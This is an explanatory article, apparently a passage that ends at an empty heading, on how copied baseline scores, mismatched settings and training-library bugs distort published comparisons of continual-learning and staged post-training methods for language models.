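# Reproducibility problems in reported comparisons of sequentially trained models

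## What is compared when models are trained in stages?

Sequential training means training one model on several datasets or objectives in turn, with each stage starting from the weights (the learned numbers inside a neural network) that the last stage produced. Most large language models are trained this way, as are the models in continual learning, a research field that studies how a network can learn new tasks without losing old ones. Researchers in both areas compare a new method with older ones, called baselines, by training models with each and reporting how much each model learned and how much it kept. These comparisons go wrong when researchers copy a baseline's score from an earlier paper, tune their own method more than the baselines, let one method see more old data, or train each model only once. These errors matter more when what a model supposedly kept is a safety property, such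 as refusing harmful requests.

### Benchmarks and post-training

In a continual-learning benchmark, a researcher splits a dataset into tasks and trains a model on them one after another. In Split MNIST, a common example, the model learns to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, then 2s from 3s, and so on through five tasks. The usual reason for training in stages is that old data may not be available later. Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, give the example of a diagnostic system that a second hospital refines on its own patients, while the first hospital's records have to stay where they are.

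Language models go through longer and less uniform stages. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes training as a series of phases, each of which starts from the previous phase's parameters. Each phase is a stage, just as each pair of digits is. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document one such series in full. They pretrained their base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (word fragments), continued with 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then extended the models to long documents. Post-training followed. For the version that reasons before it answers, this consisted of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers; and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well with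 an automatic checker or a judging model.

Forgetting is the main concern in both settings, because ordinary training does nothing to protect what a model learned in earlier stages. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, call it the central obstacle of classical continual learning. They also regard post-training as "a continual-learning problem in its own right", in which later rounds can erode instruction following and safety alignment. It is less clear how severe forgetting is in practice. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 combinations of model and training with their starting checkpoints and found mostly low to moderate forgetting, far less than the continual-learning literature had suggested.

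Forgetting here means the fall in a model's score on an earlier task after later training. A lower score does not prove that the model has lost the knowledge. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports experiments with an artificial grammar in which fine-tuning quickly stopped models from generating text with certain deleted rules. The models could still interpret those rules in context, and lost that ability only after much longer fine-tuning.

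### The score table

Here a(i,j) is the accuracy on task i after stage j. With T tasks and T stages, the scores form a square table with a row for each task and a column for each stage. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed a table of this kind but put the stage first. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, put the task first, as here. The order is worth checking before using any paper's formula. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, define their scores with one order and use the other in their worked example.

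Three summaries of the table recur throughout the literature:

Average final accuracy = [a(1,T) + a(2,T) + … + a(T,T)] / T

Backward transfer = the average, over tasks i = 1 to T−1, of a(i,T) − a(i,i)

Forgetting = the average, over tasks i = 1 to T−1, of [the highest a(i,j) for j = i to T−1] − a(i,T)

Backward transfer compares the final score on a task with the score just after that task's own stage, so a negative value means loss. Forgetting compares the final score with the best score at any earlier stage since the model learned the task, and a positive value means loss. The two measures can give different amounts of loss, as in an example from Chaudhry and colleagues where accuracy on the first task runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 over four stages. Forgetting is 0.3, but backward transfer is only −0.2 because it is measured from 0.7 instead of the later peak of 0.8. The choice of baseline also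 matters for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that Ettinger and colleagues trained. On AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, it scored 69.1 after supervised fine-tuning, 78.6 after preference training, 74.2 after reinforcement learning and 69.1 again after a longer run of reinforcement learning. Its final score was 9.5 points below its best but the same as its score after supervised fine-tuning.

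Papers also use the name "forgetting" for different formulas, so comparing their numbers requires checking the definitions. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) includes the final stage when finding the best score, so its forgetting cannot be negative. A task that scores 70, then 60, then 75 has forgetting of −5 by the formula above and 0 by this paper's. *FreeMOCA* (2026) counts only the negative part of backward transfer. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) keeps the formula above but reverses the sign of backward transfer and calls it "negative backward transfer", so lower is better.

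A small invented example shows how much the average leaves out. Two methods, A and B, each learn three tasks.

| | A, just after learning | A, at the end | B, just after learning | B, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90 | 70 | 82 | 80 |
| Task 2 | 88 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Task 3 | 90 | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| Average | 89.3 | 80 | 80.7 | 80 |

Both finish at 80. Backward transfer is [(70 − 90) + (80 − 88)] / 2 = −14 for A and [(80 − 82) + (80 − 80)] / 2 = −1 for B. Task 3 is excluded because no training follows it. Calculating forgetting also requires the score on task 1 after stage 2. A's forgetting is 14 if that score was 90 or less and 16 if it was 94, while its backward transfer is −14 in both cases.

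It is tempting to conclude that B is better. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato recommend roughly that: between models of similar average accuracy, prefer the one with larger backward and forward transfer (forward transfer being the benefit of earlier training to a task the model has yet to learn). But the quantities are tied together. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) reports the average score just after each task's own stage as "learning accuracy", and it follows from the definitions that

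Average final accuracy = learning accuracy + [(T−1)/T] × backward transfer

For A this gives 89.3 − 9.3 = 80, and for B 80.7 − 0.7 = 80. So when two methods tie on the final average, the one with better backward transfer must have learned its tasks less well initially. It may still be the better choice, since A's scores on old tasks were falling when training stopped and a fourth task could push them lower. On its own, though, backward transfer favors models that learn little, and one that ignored its training data entirely would get a perfect score of zero.

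Chaudhry and colleagues therefore pair forgetting with "intransigence", the gap in performance on a new task between the sequentially trained model and one trained on all the data so far. Strongly protecting performance on old tasks tends to widen this gap. The survey *Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) found that plain fine-tuning, which does nothing to protect old tasks, had the lowest intransigence.

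Post-training a language model rarely yields a square table, because most benchmarks do not belong to any one stage. Researchers instead choose some abilities to improve and others to monitor. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports the gain on a target task next to the average drop on other tasks, and finds larger drops after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning. Even a single benchmark score can hide changes, because it is an average. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before a stage, then loses ten of those answers and gains ten others, its score is still 80. Harmon and colleagues therefore count losses and gains separately. They also subtract the changes that guessing would produce, which can be large. Two models that guess at random on two-option questions will show a switch from right to wrong on a quarter of the items.

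### What counts as a good score

An average of 80 is hard to interpret without a reference point, and papers generally use three. Sequential fine-tuning trains on each stage in turn and does nothing to prevent forgetting. Joint training mixes the data of all tasks, so no task comes before another. Training a separate model for each task rules out forgetting but also most sharing between tasks.

The next table gives average final accuracy, in percent, from two papers. Wang and colleagues trained the language model T5-large on text tasks using O-LoRA, which confines each new task's updates to directions earlier tasks did not use. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained small networks on 20 tasks of rotated digits using GEM, which stores examples from earlier tasks and corrects any update likely to raise the error on them.

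| | Wang and colleagues, standard benchmark | Wang and colleagues, 15 tasks | Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, one pass over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 28.5 | 7.4 | 53 |
| Separate model per task | 70.0 | 78.1 | 56 |
| Joint training | 80.0 | 76.5 | 83 |
| The authors' new method | 75.8 | 69.6 | 86 |

Both papers describe joint training as an upper bound, but each reports a method that beat it. Separate models did so on the 15 text tasks, and GEM did so on the digits. The jointly trained model's score depends on its training settings, so other settings would have given a different bound. The separate models' scores also depend on how they were set up. On the digits, each had only a twentieth of the shared network's hidden units, which may explain much of their poor performance. Claims such as "within four points of the upper bound" depend on all of these choices.

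### Replay, seeds, orders and checkpoints

Replay means mixing examples from earlier stages into later training. It is the simplest remedy for forgetting, and language-model developers use it too. When Ettinger and colleagues extended their model to long documents, scores on a set of general benchmarks fell by 2.5 points with a trial mix containing 34% short texts, and by 0.8 points with one containing 66%. The replay budget is how much old data a method may store and how often it may train on that data.

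A seed is the number that sets the random choices of a training run, such as the initial weights and the shuffling of the data. Task order is the order in which the model is trained on the tasks, and it can affect scores a great deal. Sequential fine-tuning scored from 18.9 to 41.7 across the three orders that Wang and colleagues tried on the standard benchmark.

An intermediate checkpoint is a copy of the model saved before the end of training. Outsiders can measure a model's scores at the middle stages only if its developers release these checkpoints. *Represented but misread* (2026) could follow the effects of post-training stage by stage in three of its six base models, because the developers of OLMo and Apertus had published a checkpoint after each stage.

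### Three meanings of "reproducible"

Suppose a paper reports a score of 81 for its new method and 80 for a baseline. One reader runs the published code with the same seed and gets 81 again. Another changes the seed and gets 78. A third tries different tasks and finds that the baseline scores higher. Each reader has tested a different kind of reproducibility.

McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues (2019), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health*, name three kinds of replicability. Technical replicability means that the same code and data give the same number. Statistical replicability means that the result holds after a change that shouldn't matter, such as a new seed or a new split of the data. Conceptual replicability means that the effect appears again in a different setup that still fits the description of the claim. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024)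 instead starts from an older division into the reproducibility of methods, results and inferences. It is easier to keep the distinctions apart by asking whether the same code gives the same number, whether a fresh run gives a similar number, and whether the conclusion holds in a slightly different setup.

The middle question gets the least attention. McDermott and colleagues reviewed more than 300 machine-learning papers. Among those on language processing, about half released code and about two thirds used several datasets, but only a third reported any variance around their results. In computer vision, only 17% reported variance. The papers date from around 2018 and practice may have changed since, but a fresh run is still expensive. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs to train and test a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from scratch, and they put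 the cost at $2.75 million. Few groups can repeat that to measure how much the scores vary.

Training variance is the difference in score between models trained separately with the same recipe. Sampling variance is the difference in score between repeated tests of one fixed model, whose answers contain some randomness. Sampling variance takes much less compute to measure. Ettinger and colleagues tested 14 models three times each and found an average standard deviation of 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and under 0.2 on PopQA, a test of factual recall. A one-point gap on GPQA could therefore come from sampling variance alone.

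### What has to match

Mundt, Lang and colleagues (2021), in *CLEVA-Compass*, argue that continual learning has no single correct protocol, since applications differ, and that authors should instead make their choices explicit. Within any one comparison, however, the methods need to share the following:

- The starting model. Ettinger and colleagues got more out of reinforcement learning when it followed preference training than when it followed supervised fine-tuning directly, so two reinforcement-learning methods with different starting checkpoints are not on equal terms.
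- The training data at each stage, including where the answers came from. *Retaining by Doing* tests supervised fine-tuning on the model's own earlier answers separately from fine-tuning on another model's answers.
- The replay budget. Zero is also a budget, and a method that stores nothing is solving a harder problem than one with a memory.
- Compute, including the number of passes over the data. Going from one pass to five lowered sequential fine-tuning from 53% to 43% on the rotated digits and raised GEM from 86% to 89%, so the choice of pass count alone widened the gap by 13 points.
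- Tuning effort. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato searched 7 settings for sequential fine-tuning and 70 for elastic weight consolidation, a method with an extra strength parameter. Identical search grids are often impossible, but authors can give each method a comparable chance.
- The task orders, with every method going through the same ones.
- The test procedure. In the last task of Split MNIST, a model that knows which task an image belongs to chooses between 8 and 9, while a model without that hint chooses among ten digits, which Chaudhry and colleagues describe as a much harder problem. For language models the procedure includes the prompt, the randomness of sampling and the permitted length of an answer. Ettinger and colleagues held every model to the same 32,000-token limit, and acknowledged that some of the rivals would probably have done better with more.

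## What goes wrong when baseline scores are copied from earlier papers?

Authors often combine their own measurements with scores from earlier papers in one results table. A copied score may be accurate for the original experiment, but if that experiment used different data, settings or prompts, the comparison fails the conditions listed above, and nothing in the table shows it.

The resulting error can be very large. On the standard benchmark of four text-classification tasks, Wang and colleagues reported 75.8 for O-LoRA and 28.5 for sequential fine-tuning of the same model, T5-large. A year later Du, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Continual Learning Abilities in Language Models*, fine-tuned T5-large on those four tasks themselves and got 75.7. O-LoRA's lead over sequential fine-tuning is 47.3 points with the first baseline score and 0.1 with the second. In two of Du and colleagues'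 smaller experiments, sequential fine-tuning scored 76.5, slightly above O-LoRA. On the longer sequence of 15 tasks, O-LoRA scored 69.6, while sequential fine-tuning scored 7.4 in the earlier paper and 68.3 in the later one.

### Where the 28.5 came from

The number is older than O-LoRA. *Progressive Prompts* (Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues, 2023) reports the same row of scores for the three task orders (18.9, 24.9 and 41.7) and credits it to *LFPT5* (Qin and Joty, 2021). Qin and Joty were studying how a model learns from very few examples, and they trained on 16 per class, or 528 in total for the 33 classes in these four datasets.

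Wang and colleagues write that they follow this set-up, but they don't give the number of training examples for the four-task benchmark. They probably used more than 16 examples per class, because according to their appendix they made one pass over the data in batches of 64. With 528 examples, that would mean about ten updates in total, hardly enough to reach 75.8. Du and colleagues, who adapted the O-LoRA code, also set aside 1,000 training examples per task for choosing settings, which would be impossible with 16 per class. The models that scored 28.5 and 75.8 were therefore almost certainly trained on very different amounts of data.

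The same problem affects the 70.0 for separate models. Razdaibiedina and colleagues got that score with the small training sets. Wang and colleagues print it next to their 75.8 and infer from the gap that O-LoRA "leverages knowledge from past tasks". That may be true, but if the separate models had far less training data, that alone could explain the gap. The 75.1 for Progressive Prompts, a method that trains a short added prompt for each task, is also hard to compare with O-LoRA's score. Progressive Prompts used the small training sets too, but its input identified the task each question belonged to, and O-LoRA's does not.

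With 16 examples per class, separate models scored 70.0 and sequential fine-tuning scored 28.5, which is good evidence of severe forgetting in that setting. The mistake was to copy the 28.5 into a table about a different setting.

### Learning rate, data and prompts

Du and colleagues noticed the discrepancy and suspected that the baseline's settings were the cause. They fine-tuned T5-large at four learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights, and printed the results under the copied row.

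| Sequential fine-tuning | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied row | 18.9 | 24.9 | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Learning rate 0.001 | 23.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 22.2 |
| Learning rate 0.0003 | 53.1 | 50.8 | 31.9 | 45.3 |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 74.4 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| Learning rate 0.00003 | 75.0 | 76.1 | 77.2 | 76.1 |

A model that scores 90% on the last of four tasks and 0% on the other three averages 22.5%. Training at a learning rate of 0.001 gave roughly this result. Lowering the rate to 0.0001 eliminated most of the forgetting of earlier tasks.

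The baseline score of 28.5 had already been published when Wang and colleagues reported it, so they can't have caused it by training the baseline at too high a learning rate, even though they list a rate of 0.001 for their T5 experiments. Du and colleagues found that a badly chosen learning rate can produce a score that low even with plenty of data. That doesn't show whether the learning rate or the tiny training sets caused the low score in 2021. Training on 16 examples per class at all four rates would answer that question.

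Prompts may also account for some of the gap. Wang and colleagues put an instruction and the list of permitted answers into every question. Qin and Joty trained the model to turn a text directly into a label word, such as "wonderful" for a five-star review. A model given the permitted answers in the question doesn't have to recall them, so it should seem to forget less. None of these papers measures this effect.

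### O-LoRA's own score held up better than its baseline's

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. The LoRA version of sequential fine-tuning trains the same added weights on every task in turn. Another variant gives each task a new set, and O-LoRA does the same but also limits the directions of updates. Several papers report results for all three methods with T5-large on the 15 text tasks, including *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Language Models* (Liang and Li, 2025) and the survey *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The last two columns below show averages over two task orders, and the other columns show averages over three.

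| Average final accuracy, 15 tasks | Wang and colleagues | Du and colleagues | Liang and Li | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same LoRA weights throughout | 1.6 | 46.0 | 41.6 | 45.1 |
| New LoRA weights for each task | 61.2 | 64.7 | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| O-LoRA | 69.6 | 69.5 | 71.1 | 66.2 |

O-LoRA's score is between 66 and 71 in all four papers, but its simplest LoRA baseline scores 1.6 in the paper that introduced O-LoRA and above 40 in every later one. The learning rate doesn't explain the difference, since Du and colleagues also used 0.001 for LoRA.

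The 1.6 was suspect from the start. In one of the three orders, the last three tasks are all two-way questions, such as whether a statement is true. A model that guessed on those three and failed everything else would average 10 over the 15 tasks, but the printed score for that order is 1.9. The model must have been failing on tasks it had just trained on, probably by giving answers outside the permitted list. That looks more like a broken training run than forgetting, and authors who copied the row could have noticed the problem without training anything.

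Researchers probably check their own method's score much more carefully than their baselines' scores. If so, it is safer to copy a method's score from the paper that proposed it than from a paper that used it as a baseline. O-LoRA still outperforms sequential LoRA, but by 21 to 30 points instead of 68. If Du and colleagues' runs are right, it has no advantage over ordinary full fine-tuning.

Du and colleagues print identical O-LoRA scores twice, once marked as copied and once among their own results, so their O-LoRA score of 69.5 may not come from a fresh run. On the four-task benchmark, both rows give 76.6, whereas Wang and colleagues published 75.8. Du and colleagues' new method, MIGU, updates only the weights that produce the largest outputs on the current data, and O-LoRA with MIGU added scores 76.6. The main results table compares this with 75.8 and reports a gain of 0.8 points, but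 there is no gain over the 76.6 in the appendix.

### Later copies and their slips

Cao and Wu (2025) still reported the old scores after the re-run. Their paper, *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning*, proposes OLieRA, which multiplies the model's weights by a learned factor, whereas O-LoRA adds to them. Their table repeats 28.5 for sequential fine-tuning, 70.0 for separate models and 80.0 for joint training. It marks no row as copied, and its caption describes all results as averages over three independent runs. OLieRA scores 79.6, which is 51.1 points above the copied fine-tuning score and 3.9 points above the fine-tuning score from Du and colleagues.

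OLieRA leads O-LoRA by 3.8 points, but part of that lead may not come from the new idea. Cao and Wu trained OLieRA for two passes over the data, while Wang and colleagues trained O-LoRA for one. Cao and Wu also tested a version of OLieRA that adds to the weights in the ordinary way and still keeps the tasks' updates apart, much like O-LoRA. It averaged 77.2, which is 1.4 points above the copied O-LoRA score. Those 1.4 points could come from the second pass or from a difference in how the two methods keep updates apart. Running O-LoRA for two passes would have shown which.

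Copying by hand also introduces plain errors, and this one family of tables contains at least three likely ones:

- Cao and Wu give sequential LoRA 0.6, 1.9 and 1.6 on the three long task orders, with an average of 1.6. The original row reads 2.3, 0.6 and 1.9, with an average of 1.6. The numbers have slipped one column to the left, and the three printed scores no longer average to the printed average.
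- Du and colleagues list joint training on the 15 tasks as 80.0 in their main table and 76.5 in their appendix. The second is the figure in the paper they copied from. One of their own combinations scores 76.5, so it either falls 3.5 points short of joint training or equals it.
- For LFPT5, the method of Qin and Joty, Razdaibiedina and colleagues copy scores of 47.6, 52.6 and 57.9 on the three short orders. Wang and colleagues print 67.6, 72.6 and 77.9, exactly 20 points higher each time.

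A fresh run is unlikely to produce three gaps of exactly 20 points, so somebody probably mistyped the last row. The error may be in the O-LoRA paper, which claims an improvement of over 24% on LFPT5 in its text but shows only 3.1 points in its table. The lower scores would give 23.1 points. The choice of scores also matters for Razdaibiedina and colleagues, who report an improvement of more than 20% over LFPT5. With the higher scores, their lead would be 2.4 points. Du and colleagues and Cao and Wu both reprint the higher average.

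### When the methods are close

The copied scores in the examples so far were off by tens of points, but much smaller errors matter when methods score nearly the same. Du and colleagues also trained RoBERTa, an older language model, on six collections of unlabeled text in turn, three of product or restaurant reviews and three of academic papers. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the final model on a classification task from each field. For one rival method, DAS, which limits how much training changes the parts of the network that matter for what the model already knows, they printed the published score and, beneath it, the score from their own run. Macro-F1 measures accuracy, counting every class equally, however rare it is.

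| | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DAS, copied | 77.90 | 81.90 |
| DAS, re-run | 76.59 | 81.07 |
| Plain sequential training | 76.36 | 80.77 |
| Plain sequential training with MIGU | 76.73 | 81.19 |

DAS beats plain training by 1.54 points of macro-F1 with its copied score, but by only 0.23 with its re-run score. MIGU trails DAS by 1.17 points when the copied score is used and leads by 0.14 when the re-run score is used. In accuracy, MIGU likewise moves from 0.71 points behind DAS to 0.12 ahead. The two DAS scores differ by 1.31 points of macro-F1, while the three scores in the table that Du and colleagues measured themselves are within 0.37 points of each other. These averages don't support a firm ranking of the three methods.

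Du and colleagues adapted the original DAS code, so a different implementation is not an obvious cause of the difference between the two DAS scores, but the original authors may have known better settings. The published score is fair evidence of how good DAS can be. The re-run is better for deciding whether MIGU beats DAS, because all three methods then share the same machines, data handling and fine-tuning procedure.

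Re-running a method also gives its score at every stage, which a copied average does not. On the first two collections, DAS had an accuracy of 80.30, against 79.69 for plain training. On the last two, it had 81.16, against 82.07. DAS seems to have kept more of the early material and learned less of the late material, but these differences almost cancel out in the average. The copied average of 77.90 is not enough to calculate forgetting or backward transfer.

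### A unified comparison that mostly repeats an earlier table

The best check on copied scores would be for one group to rerun every method under the same conditions. Chen and colleagues appear to offer this. They warn that different models, benchmarks and training budgets make comparison across papers misleading, and they present seven methods "under a unified protocol". All seven use T5-large, on the 15 classification tasks and on SuperNI, a more varied set, with two task orders for each. Each method has a final score and a forgetting score for every order, which makes 56 figures in total.

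Of the 56 figures in Chen and colleagues' table, 44 match Liang and Li's figures from the year before to the second decimal place. Separate training runs don't agree that closely. Running the same code with the same seeds might produce identical figures, but then the other 12 should match too, and they don't. Most of the table almost certainly comes from the earlier paper or from a source the two share, although Chen and colleagues mark nothing as copied.

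This weakens some of the survey's findings. LFPT5 has the highest average score, 50.69, just ahead of a method called TaSL at 50.01. But Liang and Li had themselves copied the LFPT5 row from a still earlier paper, so its score has probably been copied twice.

The 12 figures that differ belong to the three LoRA methods compared above, on the 15 tasks. Mixing them with the older figures adds to the gap between methods. TaSL averages 72.2 on those tasks in both papers, but O-LoRA averages 71.1 in Liang and Li's table and 66.2 in the survey's, so TaSL's lead grows from 1.1 points to 6.1. The survey also uses sequential LoRA to show how much task order matters, with scores of 34.48 on one order and 55.79 on the other. Liang and Li got 49.46 and 33.81 on what appear to be the same two orders, so the order that was harder in the survey was easier in their results.

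The survey cannot be used to check the 28.5 because it includes neither full fine-tuning nor the four-task benchmark. The 75.7 therefore still depends on the runs by Du and colleagues.

### Why authors copy

The obvious reason to copy scores is that rerunning every baseline takes a lot of computation. Cao and Wu's table has 11 sequentially trained methods besides their own, each on six task orders, which would take 66 training runs before any repeats. Old code can also be hard to run. In *LibContinual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a field in which methods depend on different deep-learning frameworks, conflicting software versions and inconsistent data processing. Reviewers can also ask for another baseline late in the process, when copying a row takes a minute and getting somebody else's code to work may take weeks.

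Copying published scores can also be defended as fairer to the competing method. When authors re-run that method and get a lower score, readers may suspect they didn't try very hard. The DAS re-run came out 1.31 points below the published figure, and that drop put MIGU ahead. Using the published score compares the new method with the competing method's stronger result.

The fairness argument for copying scores applies to a rival method's own headline result, but not to sequential fine-tuning, which has no inventor to object when the score is too low. Copying that baseline tends to favor the new method, as the 28.5 did for O-LoRA and later for OLieRA. The argument that rerunning takes too much compute is also weak for this baseline, because plain fine-tuning usually needs the least compute of the methods compared. On the first three of the six text collections, it took Du and colleagues 67.5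 minutes on two GPUs, while DAS took 189.5. Liang and Li could train T5-large on a single GPU. For the largest language models, compute is a real barrier, and outsiders may have only published scores to use.

Shared software removes some of these obstacles. Li and colleagues re-implemented 19 continual-learning methods for image classification in one library, with common code for training, data and evaluation, so researchers can run a competing method without having to get its original code working. Many of the methods did much worse when the team allowed only a single pass over the data, mixed unrelated classes within a task, or gave all methods the same memory budget. Even a re-implementation that exactly matched a published score would therefore confirm it only for the conditions of the original paper.

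### When copying is safe

Copying a score is reasonable when the original experiment matches the new one on all the conditions listed earlier, from the starting model to the test procedure. Checking this requires reading the paper in which the score was first measured. The 28.5, for example, dates from 2021 and was not measured in O-LoRA's setting, though it appears to have been. A copied score also carries over the effects of any software bug in the original experiment, which comparing the written settings will not reveal.

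Authors can check copied baseline scores with little work by re-running two of the methods, plain sequential fine-tuning and one strong rival. If fine-tuning scores 75.7 in the re-run but 28.5 in the earlier paper, the other scores from that paper need checking before anyone relies on them. If the rival's score differs by about a point, that difference is a rough guide to how large a gap between methods must be to count as a real difference.

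In the RoBERTa results, the score for DAS changed by 1.31 points when Du and colleagues re-ran it. They copied the scores of three other methods instead of re-running them, and all three are below plain training's 76.36. DER++, which replays stored examples, trails by 0.58 points, so an increase as large as the change in DAS would put it ahead. HAT-Adapter and DEMIX trail by 1.73 and 1.66 points, which is more than DAS changed, so they are probably worse than plain training. However, one re-run method is weak evidence for how much the other scores might change.

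## Were the baselines trained and tuned properly?

Rerunning a baseline under the new experiment's conditions removes the mismatches that come with copied scores, but it doesn't fix faulty training code or settings that suit the method badly. Both problems occurred in a line of research on teaching language models to reason, and they made the standard recipe look several points worse than it is.

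That recipe has two stages: supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, then reinforcement learning. Several groups have proposed mixing the two in a single stage, arguing that reinforcement learning teaches a model little about problems it never solves and that worked solutions could help with those problems. Papers on these "mixed-policy" methods reported better math scores than the two-stage recipe. But Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found two software faults that had weakened the supervised baseline. After they fixed both, the two-stage recipe beat all five mixed methods they compared it with on math.

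### How the two faults worked

The more damaging fault was in DeepSpeed, a widely used library for training large models. At each training step, the software uses a batch of examples to compute a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction in which to move each of the model's weights. A whole batch often doesn't fit in a GPU's memory, so the software splits it into micro-batches and adds up their gradients. The optimizer then uses the total to change the weights. Users who are short of GPU memory can keep the optimizer's data in the computer's ordinary memory, and DeepSpeed then has to copy the gradients there.

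The copying instruction was in a part of the program that ran only for the first micro-batch. The GPU added up the later gradients correctly, but they never reached the optimizer. If a batch of 64 examples was split into four micro-batches of 16, only the first 16 examples affected the weights. Training still finished without an error message. Limozin and colleagues fixed the fault by moving the instruction so that it ran after every micro-batch.

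DeepSpeed introduced the fault in September 2024 with *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, which was meant to correct how the library added up gradients. According to the description of DeepSpeed's 2026 repair, *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, someone had already pointed out the problem in a comment on the earlier change. A separate DeepSpeed repair, *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step*, fixed a related fault that kept only the last gradient of a step under a different configuration.

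The second fault was in how some training toolkits averaged the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts each token. The average should give every token equal weight. OpenRLHF, a toolkit built on DeepSpeed, averaged within each small batch and then averaged the results. Suppose one batch has 10 tokens with a loss of 2 each and another has 90 tokens with a loss of 1 each. The correct average is (20 + 90) / 100 = 1.1, but averaging the batch averages gives (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5. Each token in the short batch counts nine times as much as a token in the long one, so training gives too much weight to short answers.

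Limozin and colleagues trace this error to code written for pretraining, where the two averages are equal because developers pack texts together so that every batch has the same number of tokens. In supervised fine-tuning, the answers vary in length, so the error affects almost every step. Developers at Unsloth and Hugging Face described it publicly in October 2024. Developers of the toolkit verl corrected it in November 2025, but OpenRLHF and another toolkit, Llama-Factory, still had it when Limozin and colleagues wrote their paper.

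### What the repairs changed

To measure how much the faults in OpenRLHF lowered the baseline's scores, Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 math problems with solutions generated by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They repaired the faults one at a time and ran each version with three seeds. They also trained the same baseline in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed. The scores below are averages over five math tests and one test of general knowledge.

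| Supervised baseline | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both faults | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| Loss averaging repaired | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| Optimizer repaired | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| verl | 53.8 | 0.1 |

The optimizer fault lowered the score by about five points. The averaging fault lowered it by less than one point, and three seeds are too few to be confident of a difference that small. Repairing the averaging fault did, however, make the training loss much steadier. The repaired OpenRLHF baseline and the verl baseline differ by only 0.2 points, which is good evidence that this recipe scores about 54.

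The optimizer fault changed the ranking because it lowered only the baseline's score. The developers of the mixed methods had built them in verl and trained only the separate supervised baseline with other software. The gradients logged in the faulty runs were much smaller than those in the verl runs, but a researcher would have had to train the baseline in two toolkits to notice.

### The corrected comparison

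Limozin and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to the corrected supervised model. The next table gives averages over six math tests, which resemble the training data, and over three tests of science and general knowledge, which don't. The math average isn't comparable with the 54.0 above, because it includes one more math test and leaves out general knowledge.

| | Math | Science and knowledge |
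|---|---|---|
| Supervised only, corrected | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| Two stages, 50 reinforcement steps | 55.6 | 59.2 |
| Two stages, 500 reinforcement steps | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| SRFT, as published | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| HPT, as published | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| Prefix-RFT, as published | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| LUFFY, as published | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| LUFFY, re-run | 46.3 | 58.0 |
| ReLIFT, re-run | 48.8 | 56.2 |

On math, the full two-stage recipe scores 3.8 points higher than SRFT, the best mixed method. Even the supervised model without reinforcement learning beats the published scores of LUFFY and Prefix-RFT.

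The weak baselines had different origins. LUFFY trained its baseline in OpenRLHF. Prefix-RFT copied its supervised baseline from the LUFFY paper, so it inherited the faults without running the faulty code. ReLIFT used Llama-Factory but hasn't released its exact configuration, and HPT gives no details of its supervised training. Limozin and colleagues assume that the faults affected both ReLIFT and HPT, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

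The problem with SRFT's baseline was its training settings. SRFT used a learning rate of 0.000005, a tenth of the rate behind the LUFFY and ReLIFT baselines, and batches twice as large. Limozin and colleagues repeated this in verl and got 48.3, by coincidence the same score as the faulty OpenRLHF baseline. With the LUFFY settings, the score rose to 53.8. SRFT itself averages 55.9 on these tests, so its margin over supervised fine-tuning fell from 7.6 points to 2.1. Measured against the baseline score of 49.7 that SRFT published, the original margin was 6.2 points. Either way, most of SRFT's advantage came from the baseline's settings. The remaining 2.1 points are a lead over a model with no reinforcement learning. The full two-stage recipe averages 58.9 on the same six tests, 3.0 points above SRFT.

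SRFT's own score is hard to check. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) reports that the link to SRFT's code had expired and that training kept collapsing in another group's implementation. The paper also tested a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model that SRFT's developers had released, and it performed far worse than the paper's own method. The suspected cause was a low learning rate. If so, SRFT's developers may have undertrained their own method as well as their baseline.

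### How far the correction goes

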